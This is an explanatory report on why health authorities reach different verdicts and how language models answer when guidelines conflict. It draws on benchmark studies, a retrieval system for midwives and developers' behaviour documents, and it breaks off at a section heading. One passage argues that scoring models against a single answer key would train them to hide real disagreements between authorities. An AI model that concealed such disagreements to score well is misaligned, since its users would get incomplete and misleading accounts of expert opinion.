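The two task forces reviewed much the same mammogram trials, but the American one used simulations, which this report counts as studies, to estimate the size of the benefit, and accepted more false alarms in return for it. The Canadian threshold was a minor cause, because the trial estimate for women in their fifties also fell below it and the panel still suggested screening them. On e-cigarettes, PHE mainly asked what happens to a smoker who switches, while WHO asked how vapes affect whole populations, including children. The Cass Review and the Endocrine Society rated the evidence on puberty blockers much alike but disagreed about whether it is worse to give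 them wrongly or to withhold them wrongly.

The aspartame verdicts differ because IARC's job is to identify hazards and JECFA's is to set safe limits. IARC and EFSA disagreed about facts, namely which glyphosate studies to count and whether the chemical caused the tumours in mice. On hepatitis B, the vaccine committee and the paediatricians differed over how small a risk is worth preventing in every newborn. The committee's membership had also changed, but the table has no column for that.

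Different ratings of study quality were a major cause of disagreement only for glyphosate, though people who argue about these verdicts in public often accuse the other side of misjudging the quality of the studies.

### How often guidelines disagree

These six splits are famous partly because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to how often panels disagree. *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care* (Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on preventing heart disease and stroke in people who have had neither. It extracted 581 recommendations and sorted those that answered the same clinical question into 124 groups. The guidelines were consistent in 44 groups (35%) and inconsistent in 80. Of those 80, 57 were mildly inconsistent and 11 severely. In one severe case, on statins from the age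 of 75, one guideline suggested considering them for people without diabetes whose ten-year risk was at least 7.5%, while another found too little evidence to judge.

The reviewers rated 21 of the 26 guidelines very good, so poor methods don't explain the pattern. In 29 of the 44 groups where the guidelines gave similar advice, they still assigned different levels to the evidence behind it. The totals also depend on how the reviewers defined the groups. They used narrower questions for drugs than for diet and exercise, which made drug recommendations more likely to be classed as either full agreement or sharp conflict.

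Guidelines differ much more often in the strength of their advice than in its direction. Yaacoub, Chamseddine and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging*, compared WHO's advice on chest scans for COVID-19 with 44 recommendations from other organisations on similar questions. Only 8 matched WHO's in both direction and strength. Another 28 agreed in direction but were stronger or weaker, and 8 gave the opposite advice. Only one of the recommendations stated its strength, so the researchers inferred the rest from words such as "should" and "could". Some of the mismatch may therefore come from how the recommendations were worded.

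*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the kidneys. The software used in the study identified 37 pairs of rules that gave conflicting advice for exactly the same patients, and 2,442 pairs that conflicted only when a patient had two conditions at once, such as kidney disease, which favours the drug, and low blood pressure, which counts against it. In the second group, the guideline writers may not disagree about the evidence at all, because each was thinking about a different patient.

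Agreement between guidelines isn't a reliable sign of strong evidence. *The Systematic Guideline Review* (2009) compared guidelines on chronic heart failure and found 25 consistent recommendations and 9 inconsistent ones. Fourteen of the consistent recommendations rested on weak evidence or expert opinion. In 8 of the 9 inconsistent cases, the panels evaluated the available research findings differently.

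Two bodies can both use GRADE and still disagree. *When probiotics guidelines differ* (Preidis, Szajewska and colleagues, 2026) compares an American and a European society that both used GRADE to assess probiotics for gut disorders. One of the paper's authors works for an international probiotics association. At least one society made a recommendation for each of eight conditions, and the two never fully agreed, although for most of the conditions only one had issued advice. The Americans excluded trials in which patients knew what they were taking, and gave more weight to North American evidence. The Europeans required at least two trials of a given product. For premature babies, the American panel considered six outcomes, including death and blood infection, while the European panel concentrated on one serious bowel disease. Each choice is reasonable, and together they produced different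 lists of recommended products.

For children with acute gastroenteritis, the American society conditionally recommended against probiotics, while the European one conditionally recommended four products. Preidis and colleagues point out that this conflict matters less in practice than it appears to, because a conditional recommendation in either direction means the doctor should help the family decide.

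### Choosing between reviews

Panels can also diverge before they rate any evidence, because they start from different systematic reviews. According to *A Case Study of Discordant Overlapping Meta-Analyses* (2014), 67% of a random sample of meta-analyses of trials published in 2010 had at least one other meta-analysis on the same topic. By 2012, researchers had published 21 meta-analyses on vitamin D and fractures, but they found only 14 relevant trials for the 21st.

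Reviews of the same question often use different trials. *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* (Useem, Brennan and colleagues, 2015) matched 40 pairs of reviews of heart and circulation treatments by condition, treatment, outcome and approximate date. The pairs drew on 344 trials, of which only 129 appeared in both reviews in a pair. The reviews disagreed in 15 pairs. In seven, one review found a statistically significant effect and the other did not. In five, the effects pointed in opposite directions, and in three, one effect was at least twice the size of the other. Reviews that reported an effect at least twice as large as their counterpart's were cited more often, so a reader who picks the best-known review may be picking the one that makes the treatment look more effective.

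In 1997 Jadad and colleagues published a guide for doctors who face conflicting reviews. The reader first compares the reviews' questions and, if they differ, picks the review whose question is closest to the decision at hand. If the questions match, the reader checks whether the reviews include the same trials. Where they do, the reader prefers the better-conducted review or, if both are equally good, compares how the reviewers extracted and combined the data. Where the trials differ, the reader compares the rules for selecting them. If the rules match, the reader looks at how well each team searched for trials and applied the rules. If the rules differ, the reader considers factors such as the quality of the trials, whether unpublished and foreign-language trials were eligible, and whether the reviewers had data on individual patients.

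The order is sensible, but people don't apply it consistently. In *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?*, Lunny, Thirugnanasampanthar and colleagues (2022) took 21 studies that had used the guide to choose a review, repeated the exercise without seeing the original choices, and chose differently in 13. The direction of the findings was the same in 18 of the 21, so the choice of review usually mattered less than the disagreement suggests. Most of the studies concerned bones and joints, so the result may not carry over to public health disputes. Lunny and colleagues advise readers to prefer the review that best fits their question, is most recent, includes the most trials and has the lowest risk of bias.

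Experts can disagree even when they have the same data. In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2008), Shrier, Boivin and colleagues gave eight experienced reviewers the same evidence on whether intravenous magnesium saves lives after a heart attack. The reviewers received 23 trials in six stages. After ten trials with 3,685 patients, the pooled odds of death were about a third lower with magnesium. Five reviewers considered the benefit proven, two were unsure and one disagreed.

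The next stage included a trial of about 50,000 patients that found no effect. One standard pooling method, which lets the largest trial dominate, now showed no benefit, while another, which gives small trials more weight, still showed a large one. By the final stage, three reviewers had become more negative, four had not changed their minds and one had become more positive. Four would have recommended magnesium and four would not, including one who thought the benefit was proven. Eight reviewers are too few to show how often this happens, but the experiment shows that a very large trial may not lead experts to agree.

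### Who sits on the panel

Both cardiologists among the eight were sceptical about magnesium. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) tested whether panel members' professions predict a panel's verdict, using 12 mammography guidelines for women in their forties. Five of the eight panels that recommended routine screening included a radiologist, compared with none of the four that didn't. Primary care doctors made up 38% of guideline authors in the first group and 90% in the second. The estimated odds of recommending routine screening were six times as high with a radiologist on the panel, but with so few guidelines, the confidence interval ran from about 0.5 times to infinity.

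Raichand, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*, studied 50 reviews containing 59 conclusions about screening. They graded 12 of the 19 conclusions by clinicians as favourable (63%), compared with 13 of the 40 by other authors (32%). Six of the eight conclusions by authors who declared a relevant financial interest were favourable, compared with 10 of the 32 by authors who declared none. The reviewers' choices of study type and outcome weren't clearly linked to their conclusions. Raichand and colleagues didn't formally assess the quality of the reviews, so differences in quality may explain part of the pattern.

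Neither study shows that a specialist's presence changes a verdict, because an organisation that already favours screening may be more likely to invite radiologists. Experience may matter as much as money, since a doctor who treats advanced breast cancer sees the results of late diagnosis every week but never learns which patients were overdiagnosed. The evidence on financial interests across medicine is also inconclusive. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023) cites a review in which favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely where there were conflicts of interest, but the plausible range of 0.93 to 1.69 is compatible with a substantial bias or with none.

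### The argument from inductive risk

If a panel's background can influence its verdict, one remedy would be to keep values out of the findings and confine them to the advice. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this can't be done. Philosophers now call his reasoning the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one on incomplete evidence. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, sets it out in numbered steps, which in simpler words are:

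1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that it is probable enough.
3. Deciding how probable is enough requires a value judgement.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

The third step matters most. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one might be wrong, and Rudner held that the evidence needed depends on how serious the mistake would be. The formula used earlier for puberty blockers gives the probability needed. Suppose two toxicologists agree that a food additive is 90% likely to be harmless. One thinks that wrongly calling it harmless would be three times as bad as wrongly calling it harmful, so she needs a probability above 75% (3 ÷ 4) and writes "harmless". The other thinks it would be 20 times as bad, needs more than 95% (20 ÷ 21) and won't write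 it, so readers would assume that the two disagree about the evidence.

Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, objected that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it. A scientist can believe that the additive is harmless without deciding whether anyone should sell it. The distinction is sound for private belief, but it is less useful to a grading body because it publishes its findings so that others will act on them.

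In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of the pollutant dioxin. She argues that scientists should consider the consequences of error wherever those consequences could reach beyond science. One example is the choice of cut-off for a significant tumour count, usually 5%. A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more carcinogens, and the better choice depends on how much harm each does. IARC and EFSA may therefore have disagreed partly over values when they read the same mouse studies, even though they argued about statistics.

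Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, then accepting hypotheses isn't the scientist's job. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do, since people with different things at stake may use the same result. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey's side can reply that being 90% confident is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. But a panel that publishes a probability still has to choose the methods that produce it.

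### A test on the Canadian threshold

The Canadian panel's statement that mammograms "may make little to no difference" to breast cancer deaths among women in their forties looks like a plain finding. It combines an estimate, 0.27 fewer deaths per 1,000 with a range of 0.13 to 0.40, with a threshold of 1. Other thresholds would produce other statements from the same trials:

| Smallest important benefit, deaths per 1,000 | Position of the range | Statement |
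|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entirely below | May make little to no difference |
| 0.3 | On both sides | Depends on which error is worse |
| 0.1 | Entirely above | May prevent an important number of deaths |

Rudner's conclusion holds here, though for a slightly different reason. He was concerned with how sure a scientist must be, while the threshold sets how large a benefit must be. At a threshold of 1, uncertainty in the trial estimate hardly matters because the whole range is far below it. At 0.3, the panel would face Rudner's own problem, because it would have to decide whether it is worse to tell women wrongly that screening makes little difference or to tell them wrongly that it prevents an important number of deaths.

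Jeffrey's proposal also does fairly well. The panel published its estimate, the range and the harms, so a reader who considers 0.2 deaths per 1,000 important can ignore the panel's wording and use its numbers. The panel could also have replaced its statement with the probability that the benefit exceeds a threshold of 0.3 deaths per 1,000, which would be roughly one in three if chance variation in the trials were the only source of error.

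There are other sources too. The panel rated the certainty as "low", a GRADE category that nobody can convert into a probability and combine with the one in three. The 0.27 figure also depends on earlier choices, such as applying one relative risk to every age and counting deaths instead of years of life. A panel may choose a method simply because it thinks that method is more accurate. But when two methods are equally defensible, the panel's view of which error is worse can influence its choice, and readers can't see that influence in the final number.

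Jeffrey's division of labour suits a team that writes a systematic review. A task force must also make a recommendation, because a screening programme has to decide whether to invite people. It can still publish its threshold beside its estimate, as the Canadian task force did, so that people who disagree with the threshold can apply their own.

### Which splits more data could close

New data have the best chance of ending the glyphosate dispute, because IARC and EFSA disagree about a factual question, whether the chemical can cause cancer. But the magnesium experiment suggests that another study would not be enough unless both sides agreed beforehand how to interpret it. A large animal study could help if its raw data were public and the agencies had agreed in advance which tumours and statistical tests would count. The aspartame verdicts are already compatible, so no new data are needed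 to reconcile them.

Decades of follow-up will show how much disease e-cigarettes cause, and better studies of teenagers could narrow the dispute over whether vaping leads to smoking. But no study can settle whether a former smoker who is still addicted to nicotine counts as a success.

A new trial of mammograms could in principle show whether the Canadian trial estimate or the American models are closer to the truth. But by a standard calculation, it would need about 360,000 women in each group, followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.8 to 1.53 deaths per 1,000. The UK Age trial was less than a quarter of that size. A result near zero would undermine the American recommendation, and a benefit above 1 per 1,000 would meet the Canadian threshold. If the trial confirmed a reduction of 0.27 deaths per 1,000, both panels could keep their advice, because they would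 still disagree about how many false alarms that benefit is worth.

Given the earlier figures, panels with opposite priorities would agree on puberty blockers only if good trials showed that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of patients end up better off.

Better records of how often American hospitals fail to detect hepatitis B in mothers would show how many babies a selective vaccination policy would leave exposed. A high number might persuade some of those who want to follow Denmark. If the number were very low, both sides could accept it and still disagree about whether so small a risk justifies vaccinating every newborn.

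## How AI systems answer when authorities disagree

Some of these disagreements will last for years, and meanwhile people are asking chatbots the same questions. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) tested 35 language models, the software behind chatbots, on all 142 recommendations on the USPSTF website in May 2025.

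For each recommendation, a model wrote a question from someone to whom the recommendation applied, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and wonders about screening for an aneurysm. The researchers put the questions to 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three models in both rounds. They added a line saying the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice". Another model then judged twice whether each answer matched the official recommendation, and the researchers counted the answers on which the two judgements agreed.

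In 2025, 55% of answers matched, and in 2026, 68% did. The best model of the first round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 67% of the time, and the best of the second, Claude Opus 4.8, matched 88% of the time. The results varied a great deal by grade:

| USPSTF grade | Recommendations | Answers matching, 2025 | Answers matching, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C | 8 | 92% | 95% |
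| D | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I (insufficient evidence) | 58 | 28% | 41% |

The I statements account for about three-quarters of the mismatches in 2026. Without the I statements, the models would have matched the task force about 86% of the time. Some of those mismatches may be the models' mistakes, but other grading bodies are also most likely to have given advice where the task force has an I statement. The American Academy of Pediatrics, for example, recommends screening all toddlers for autism, while the task force had an I statement on this in 2025. A model that repeated the academy's advice would be marked as a mismatch.

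### What counted as equivocation

The judging model separately classified each answer as recommending the service, recommending against it, saying that evidence was lacking, or equivocating. The equivocating class was broad, because it included any answer that encouraged the user to look for more information or consult someone. By this measure, 98% of answers equivocated in 2025 and 85% in 2026.

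The judge could mark an answer as both matching the task force and equivocating. It did so when a pregnant user asked about breastfeeding counselling, which has a B grade, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the benefits, called the decision personal and suggested talking to a healthcare provider. The judge classed Claude Opus 4.8's answer about syphilis screening in pregnancy as a recommendation. That answer began with "Yes", cited the task force's A grade, and mentioned the user's obstetric provider only at the end.

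A hedged answer about a grade B service isn't always wrong. A chatbot might tell a 43-year-old woman who asks about mammograms that the choice depends on how she feels about false alarms. That answer departs from the task force's B and would look evasive if scored against the B alone, but it is close to what the American College of Physicians advises.

However, most of the hedging in this study can't have reflected real disagreement among the grading bodies. It appeared on nearly every topic, including many on which no major body disagrees with the task force. It also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers removed the line about hypothetical advice, the share of equivocating answers in 2026 fell from 85% to 51%, although the grading bodies disagreed as much as before. An answer that reported a real disagreement would include the names of the bodies and what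 they disagree about, and the answer on breastfeeding included neither. Johnson and Gaissmaier did not count how many answers included both, so their results don't show how often the models reported a genuine disagreement.

Hedging also explains the high score for C grades. A C grade leaves the decision to doctor and patient, so a model that gives that answer for every service will be right about every C.

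The newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5, both gave the official grade 94% of the time when the researchers asked them to grade each service on the task force's own scale. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason step by step raised the share of its advice that matched the task force's from 81% to 96%. A user who asks what the task force recommends is therefore likely to get its verdict, while one who asks "Should I do this?" may get a vaguer answer. Johnson and Gaissmaier note that countries' preventive recommendations often differ, and they leave open whether agreement with the task force is the right standard.

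### Questions that divided the specialists

A test can compare models with a whole panel's votes instead of relying on one body's verdict. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) used 81 multiple-choice questions from a breast cancer conference held in Vienna in March 2025. The conference is held so that specialists can vote on treatments for which the evidence is unclear, and 61 to 69 of them voted on each question. In August and September 2025, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 each question once, and told them to ignore anything published after February.

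The models chose the specialists' most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time, compared with about 30% for random guessing. On questions with only two options, the models did not do clearly better than chance.

To measure how united the specialists were, the researchers used a scale on which 0 is what random voting would produce and 100 is unanimity:

consensus = (share choosing the top answer − 1/number of options) ÷ (1 − 1/number of options) × 100

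With four options, a top answer that wins 40% of the votes scores 20, and one that wins 85% scores 80. With each extra point, the odds that a model agreed with the panel rose by about 4%, so they would rise roughly tenfold from 20 to 80. The models matched the specialists 75% to 100% of the time when the specialists nearly all agreed, but less than half the time when consensus was weak.

The low figure does not show that the models did worse than individual specialists, because the study did not compare the two. If 40% of the specialists chose the top answer, a specialist picked at random would also match it only 40% of the time. The models may have matched the top answer at least as often as many of the specialists did.

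The models also disagreed with one another. All four picked the same option on only 29 of the 81 questions, so the advice a doctor gets on a contested treatment may depend on which chatbot she uses. The same chatbot can also give her a different answer if she repeats the question.

An oncologist on the research team reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two models matched the panel. He attributed 18 to gaps in knowledge or faulty reasoning. In several of these, the models overlooked a major trial that one of them had used correctly elsewhere. In 14, the models had made a defensible alternative choice, and in 8 he thought they had raised a point that the evidence supported. He already knew how the panel had voted, which may have influenced his judgement. Still, the review suggests that a model's departure from a divided panel is often a mistake rather than a reasonable minority view.

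The format required the models to choose one option, so they could not report a split as their answer. A model that picked the runner-up and explained that the experts were divided would score the same as one that picked it with complete confidence.

### Documents that contradict each other

Many medical AI systems search a library of documents and give the most relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. According to *Position* (2026), a paper critical of medical AI's reliance on guidelines, one part of Google's AMIE system plans treatments by searching only clinical guidelines and citing them. This part is close to a deferring AI system, and it will encounter a split as soon as its library contains guidelines from two bodies that disagree.

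*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a small system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. Its library holds 87 documents from WHO, British and American colleges, the Tanzanian authorities and others, and for each question the model receives the three best-matching passages. While checking answers that had strayed from their sources, Ren found 16 cases in which two of the retrieved passages contradicted each other.

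In one case, a woman who vomits within three hours of taking emergency contraceptive pills should take them again according to a field manual, while WHO's guidance for the same kind of pill gives two hours. In another, WHO's training modules for midwives start the active phase of labour when the cervix has opened to 4 cm, while WHO's newer guide to monitoring labour starts it at 5 cm. Whichever passage the model follows, a checker can fault it for contradicting the other. Ren's count of sixteen such cases is probably too low, because Ren found them only among answers that had already failed a check.

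Ren lists three things the system could do: prefer the local or most recent source, show both with their origins, or warn the midwife about the conflict. Ren considers the choice among them unsolved and says clinicians need to help make it. Xie and Du, who studied conflicts between guidelines on diabetes drugs, would give such systems a ranking of medical conditions, so that an immediate danger such as low blood pressure outweighs long-term protection of the kidneys. That could settle conflicts between guidelines written for different kinds of patients, but it wouldn't help with mammograms, where the panels were considering the same kind of patient.

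WHO has changed its advice and the older document is out of date, so the two labour thresholds are not really a disagreement. Models often miss this kind of change. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about points on which an organisation had revised its own guideline. Each question offered the current advice, the superseded advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15% of the time.

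The models' accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the point where their training data ended, perhaps because older advice appears in far more documents. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, the models were between a quarter and about half as accurate as they were on current advice. Search tools helped only modestly, and sometimes not at all.

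These mistakes matter when authorities disagree because outdated advice can look like a second opinion. A model that reports the task force's 2016 grade for mammograms in a woman's forties as if it were current would describe a disagreement between the task force's old advice and its current advice.

### The same patient in two countries

Other contradictions disappear once the reader knows where each rule applies. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for conflicts between the English and Spanish documents used by a chatbot for new mothers. The tool takes an English passage, writes yes-or-no questions that the passage answers, finds Spanish passages on the same topic and answers the questions again from those. A model then classifies each pair of answers as consistent, contradictory or different because of culture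 or local practice.

One question was whether all newborns must have a heart screening test. The English answer was yes, and the Spanish answer was no, because California requires only that hospitals offer it. The human annotators labelled this a contradiction, but both answers can be right, depending on the state. Other passages did conflict, such as one stating that moderate drinking while breastfeeding is harmless and another stating that no amount of alcohol in breast milk is safe. The annotators often disagreed with the tool about which conflicts only reflected local differences, so Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues want people to check what it finds.

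Google researchers have tested whether models give the correct answer for a patient's region. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors that has an American and an international edition. They produced 731 pairs of cases from topics on which the editions differ. Each pair has one answer key for the United States and another for elsewhere. Seven of Google's Gemini models, which were told the patient's region, scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions.

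The models sometimes used the right local vocabulary, such as the British emergency number 999, while applying American criteria. Web search raised the international scores by about 4 points and made almost no difference to the American ones. Giving the models the correct edition cut the gap to 5.4 points, but with the wrong edition they did worse than with no document.

Gemini models also wrote and graded these cases, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems. But the pattern is plausible because so much medical writing in English is American. A 43-year-old Canadian woman who asks a chatbot about mammograms may well get the American advice, even if she mentions where she lives. The experiment also shows that the choice of documents in a system's library largely determines its verdicts.

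### Whose guideline is the answer key

Bergamaschi and colleagues' test is unusual in having two answer keys. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier tests of models against guidelines. Four took their answers from a single body, one from two and one from three.

To see how this affects scores, suppose a test has 100 questions, and the American and Canadian bodies disagree on 20 of them. Three models can reproduce both countries' guidelines without error but follow different rules for answering when the bodies disagree. The grader accepts only the verdict in the answer key.

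| What the model does | Score with the American key | Score with the Canadian key |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the American verdict | 100 | 80 |
| Always gives the Canadian verdict | 80 | 100 |
| Reports both when they differ | 80 | 80 |

The third model gives the fullest account of what the authorities say and gets the lowest average. A developer who trained models to do well on such a test would teach them to hide disagreements.

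Using more guidelines doesn't solve the problem by itself. Tan and colleagues collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, extracted 32,155 recommendations and wrote one conversation for each. They score each conversation against the recommendation it came from, so two conversations about similar patients can have opposite correct answers when the guidelines disagree. A model that gives consistent advice will then fail one of them, unless the country is clear from the conversation.

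The eight models tested recognised between 71% and 90% of the recommendations when these came up in a conversation, but named the source guideline only 4% to 30% of the time. A model that can't identify the source of a recommendation can't tell a user which bodies disagree. The newest of the eight dates from August 2025, and later models may do better.

Even an arithmetic question can have two official answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) gives the example of converting a dose of methadone into the equivalent amount of morphine, which doctors do to judge the risk of an overdose. The CDC used to multiply daily doses above 60 mg by 12. It now multiplies by 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. For 80 mg of methadone a day, the old rule gives 960 mg of morphine and the new one gives 376 mg. Some American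 states still appear to use the old rule, so a test that accepts only one number will mark some defensible answers wrong.

One partial remedy for test designers is to show where each answer comes from. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links every medical claim in its scoring criteria to a passage in a particular version of a source, so a critic can see whose verdict earns points. Ten models answered at least 97% of its questions on guideline knowledge correctly, but in realistic cases built from laboratory reports, they earned on average only about 17% of the points for stating the applicable rule and naming a source for it.

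The other remedy is to measure disagreement and score contested questions separately. *When Documents Disagree* (2026), which compares transplant centres' guidance, calculates the share of pairs of centres whose documents differ in a clinically meaningful way on each question. If four centres answer a question and one differs from the other three, who agree, then three of the six pairs differ and the rate is 50%. A test of models could use this rate to set aside questions for which a single answer key makes no sense.

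### The untested splits

No published test seems to have asked models about the conflicting verdicts on vaping, puberty blockers or the two American vaccine schedules. The closest is a *BMJ Open* audit of five chatbots, described in CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. In February 2025 the researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, many worded to invite misinformation. Experts rated half of the 250 answers problematic, though the chatbots did best on vaccines.

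The experts compared the answers with the scientific consensus, and many questions had only one acceptable answer. Accepting only one answer was reasonable for vaccines in early 2025, when the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics gave the same advice on the hepatitis B dose at birth. By January 2026 their schedules differed, so anyone repeating the audit then would have had to decide which one to treat as correct before scoring answers about that dose.

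### What developers and the US government ask for

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It says Claude should be calibrated, which means holding each belief with as much confidence as the evidence and reasoning support, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. On questions that divide informed people because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, the constitution says Claude should give balanced information and generally keep its own opinion to itself, but that this does not justify false balance.

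The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on describing the debate. They say the model should fairly present the significant perspectives on a topic, especially those that reliable sources support. The model should also explain how much support each view has and give it attention in proportion to that support.

An executive order of July 2025 set out the US government's "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. The first principle is that models should answer truthfully, put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is that they should be neutral and nonpartisan.

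None of the three tells a model which grading body to follow. Suppose an American woman of 43 at average risk asks whether she should have a mammogram:

| Document | What the answer would need | What the model would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | The likely benefits and harms, with as much confidence as the evidence allows | How far a panel's verdict should change its own estimate |
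| OpenAI's Model Spec | The main positions and how much support each has | Whether support means the number of bodies or the strength of the evidence |
| US federal principles | An accurate answer that admits where reliable information conflicts | Whether a dispute about values counts as conflicting information |

An AI system could satisfy all three with one answer, telling her that the US task force recommends a mammogram every two years from 40, that the American College of Physicians leaves the decision to her and her doctor, and that screening probably prevents a small number of deaths while causing many false alarms.

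The documents give different guidance if the model reads the trials differently from the task force. Suppose it concludes that the American simulations overstate the benefit. Anthropic's constitution would allow it to tell her so, with suitable caution, while an AI system that strictly deferred to authorities could not. Under OpenAI's wording, the model would mainly need to convey how much support the task force's position has. Counting the bodies that agree would be an unreliable measure of this, because several of them rely on one another's reviews.

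The federal principles don't require a model to repeat the government's advice, although the task force is a government panel and its B grade determines what her insurer must cover. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer her question would need to put any such requirement in its contract or its instructions to the model.

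## Which verdict a deferring AI system should report

The developers' written rules don't tell an AI system which grading body to follow, so anyone who builds a deferring system has to decide that separately. The argument for building one has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A graded review by an expert body is more likely to be right than an AI system's own reading of the studies.
2. A system that advises millions of people should not substitute its own opinion for the judgement of bodies that answer publicly for theirs.
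3. The system should therefore report the body's verdict.

The first premise, about accuracy, weakens as models get better at reading studies. The second, about authority, would hold even if a model read studies as well as a panel. Together they make a good argument for deferring to the bodies when they agree. When they disagree, there is no single verdict to report. The premises support ranking each body above the AI system, but give no basis for ranking one body above another.

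Disagreement between authoritative bodies also weakens the first premise. IARC and EFSA contradict each other about whether glyphosate can cause cancer, so at most one of them is right. A system that picked between two such bodies at random would be right no more than half the time on the questions they disagree about, even if both were right about nearly everything else.

The developer therefore needs a second rule for choosing among bodies. The bodies can't settle which rule to use, because each has a reason to prefer one that selects its own verdict. Someone at the company has to judge which kind of authority deserves more trust, even though the developer deferred to avoid that sort of judgement.

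### How a layperson can choose between experts

Philosophers have studied a similar problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice, someone who doesn't trust his own opinions in a field, can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, and how they answer each other
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
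- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice who can't follow the evidence may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. An AI system could apply the test more thoroughly than most people, because it can read every reply and counter-reply. But an expert may stay silent for reasons other than lacking an answer. The American Academy of Pediatrics declined to review the US health department's report on gender treatment, a process that began with a hostile executive order. A system that penalised unanswered objections would count that against the academy.

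Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns trust. Grading bodies seldom face a test like that. Nobody can observe which women were overdiagnosed, and a recommendation that depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to save one life can't turn out to be true or false.

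The other three kinds of evidence are easier to turn into rules. The system could count the bodies behind each verdict, score their methods, or prefer the most independent body. A developer might also have it report the verdict of the user's national body, the most recent verdict, or only what every body accepts. These six rules can be tested on three people: a woman of 43 at average risk who asks about mammograms, a smoker of 45 who failed to quit with patches and asks about vapes, and a 13-year-old with gender dysphoria who wants puberty blockers.

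### The user's national body

National bodies often determine what care people can get. NEJM Clinician notes that the US task force's B grade for mammograms from 40 led to wider insurance coverage. Robert Smith of the American Cancer Society, whose advice differs, says in Healio's *ACP issues new guidance on breast cancer screening* (2026) that doctors are very sensitive to what insurers must cover. A national body can also consider local disease rates and clinics.

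Some evidence suggests that public bodies also write better advice. Florez, Brouwers and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the quality of recommendations from 161 clinical practice guidelines*, had 322 people rate how well guidelines justified their recommendations. Guidelines from government-supported organisations averaged 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for those from professional societies. The guidelines dated from 2013 to 2015, long before the recent upheavals in Washington and Ottawa.

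An American woman of 43 would hear that she should have a mammogram every two years. A Canadian would hear about a draft from a task force that no longer exists. The smoker would be encouraged to switch to vapes in England, but not in a country that bans them. The 13-year-old in England would hear that puberty blockers are available only in research. The United States has no obvious national body on this subject. The BMJ (2023) names three organisations that shaped American practice, the AAP, the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH). None is part of the government, whose health department has since argued against the treatment.

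This rule is reasonable for advice but poor for factual claims. Vapour contains the same chemicals in London and Delhi, so a system that described the dangers of vapour differently in the two cities would be wrong in at least one of them. The rule also lets governments control the answer, as the reversals in American federal advice on the hepatitis B vaccine show.

### The majority of bodies

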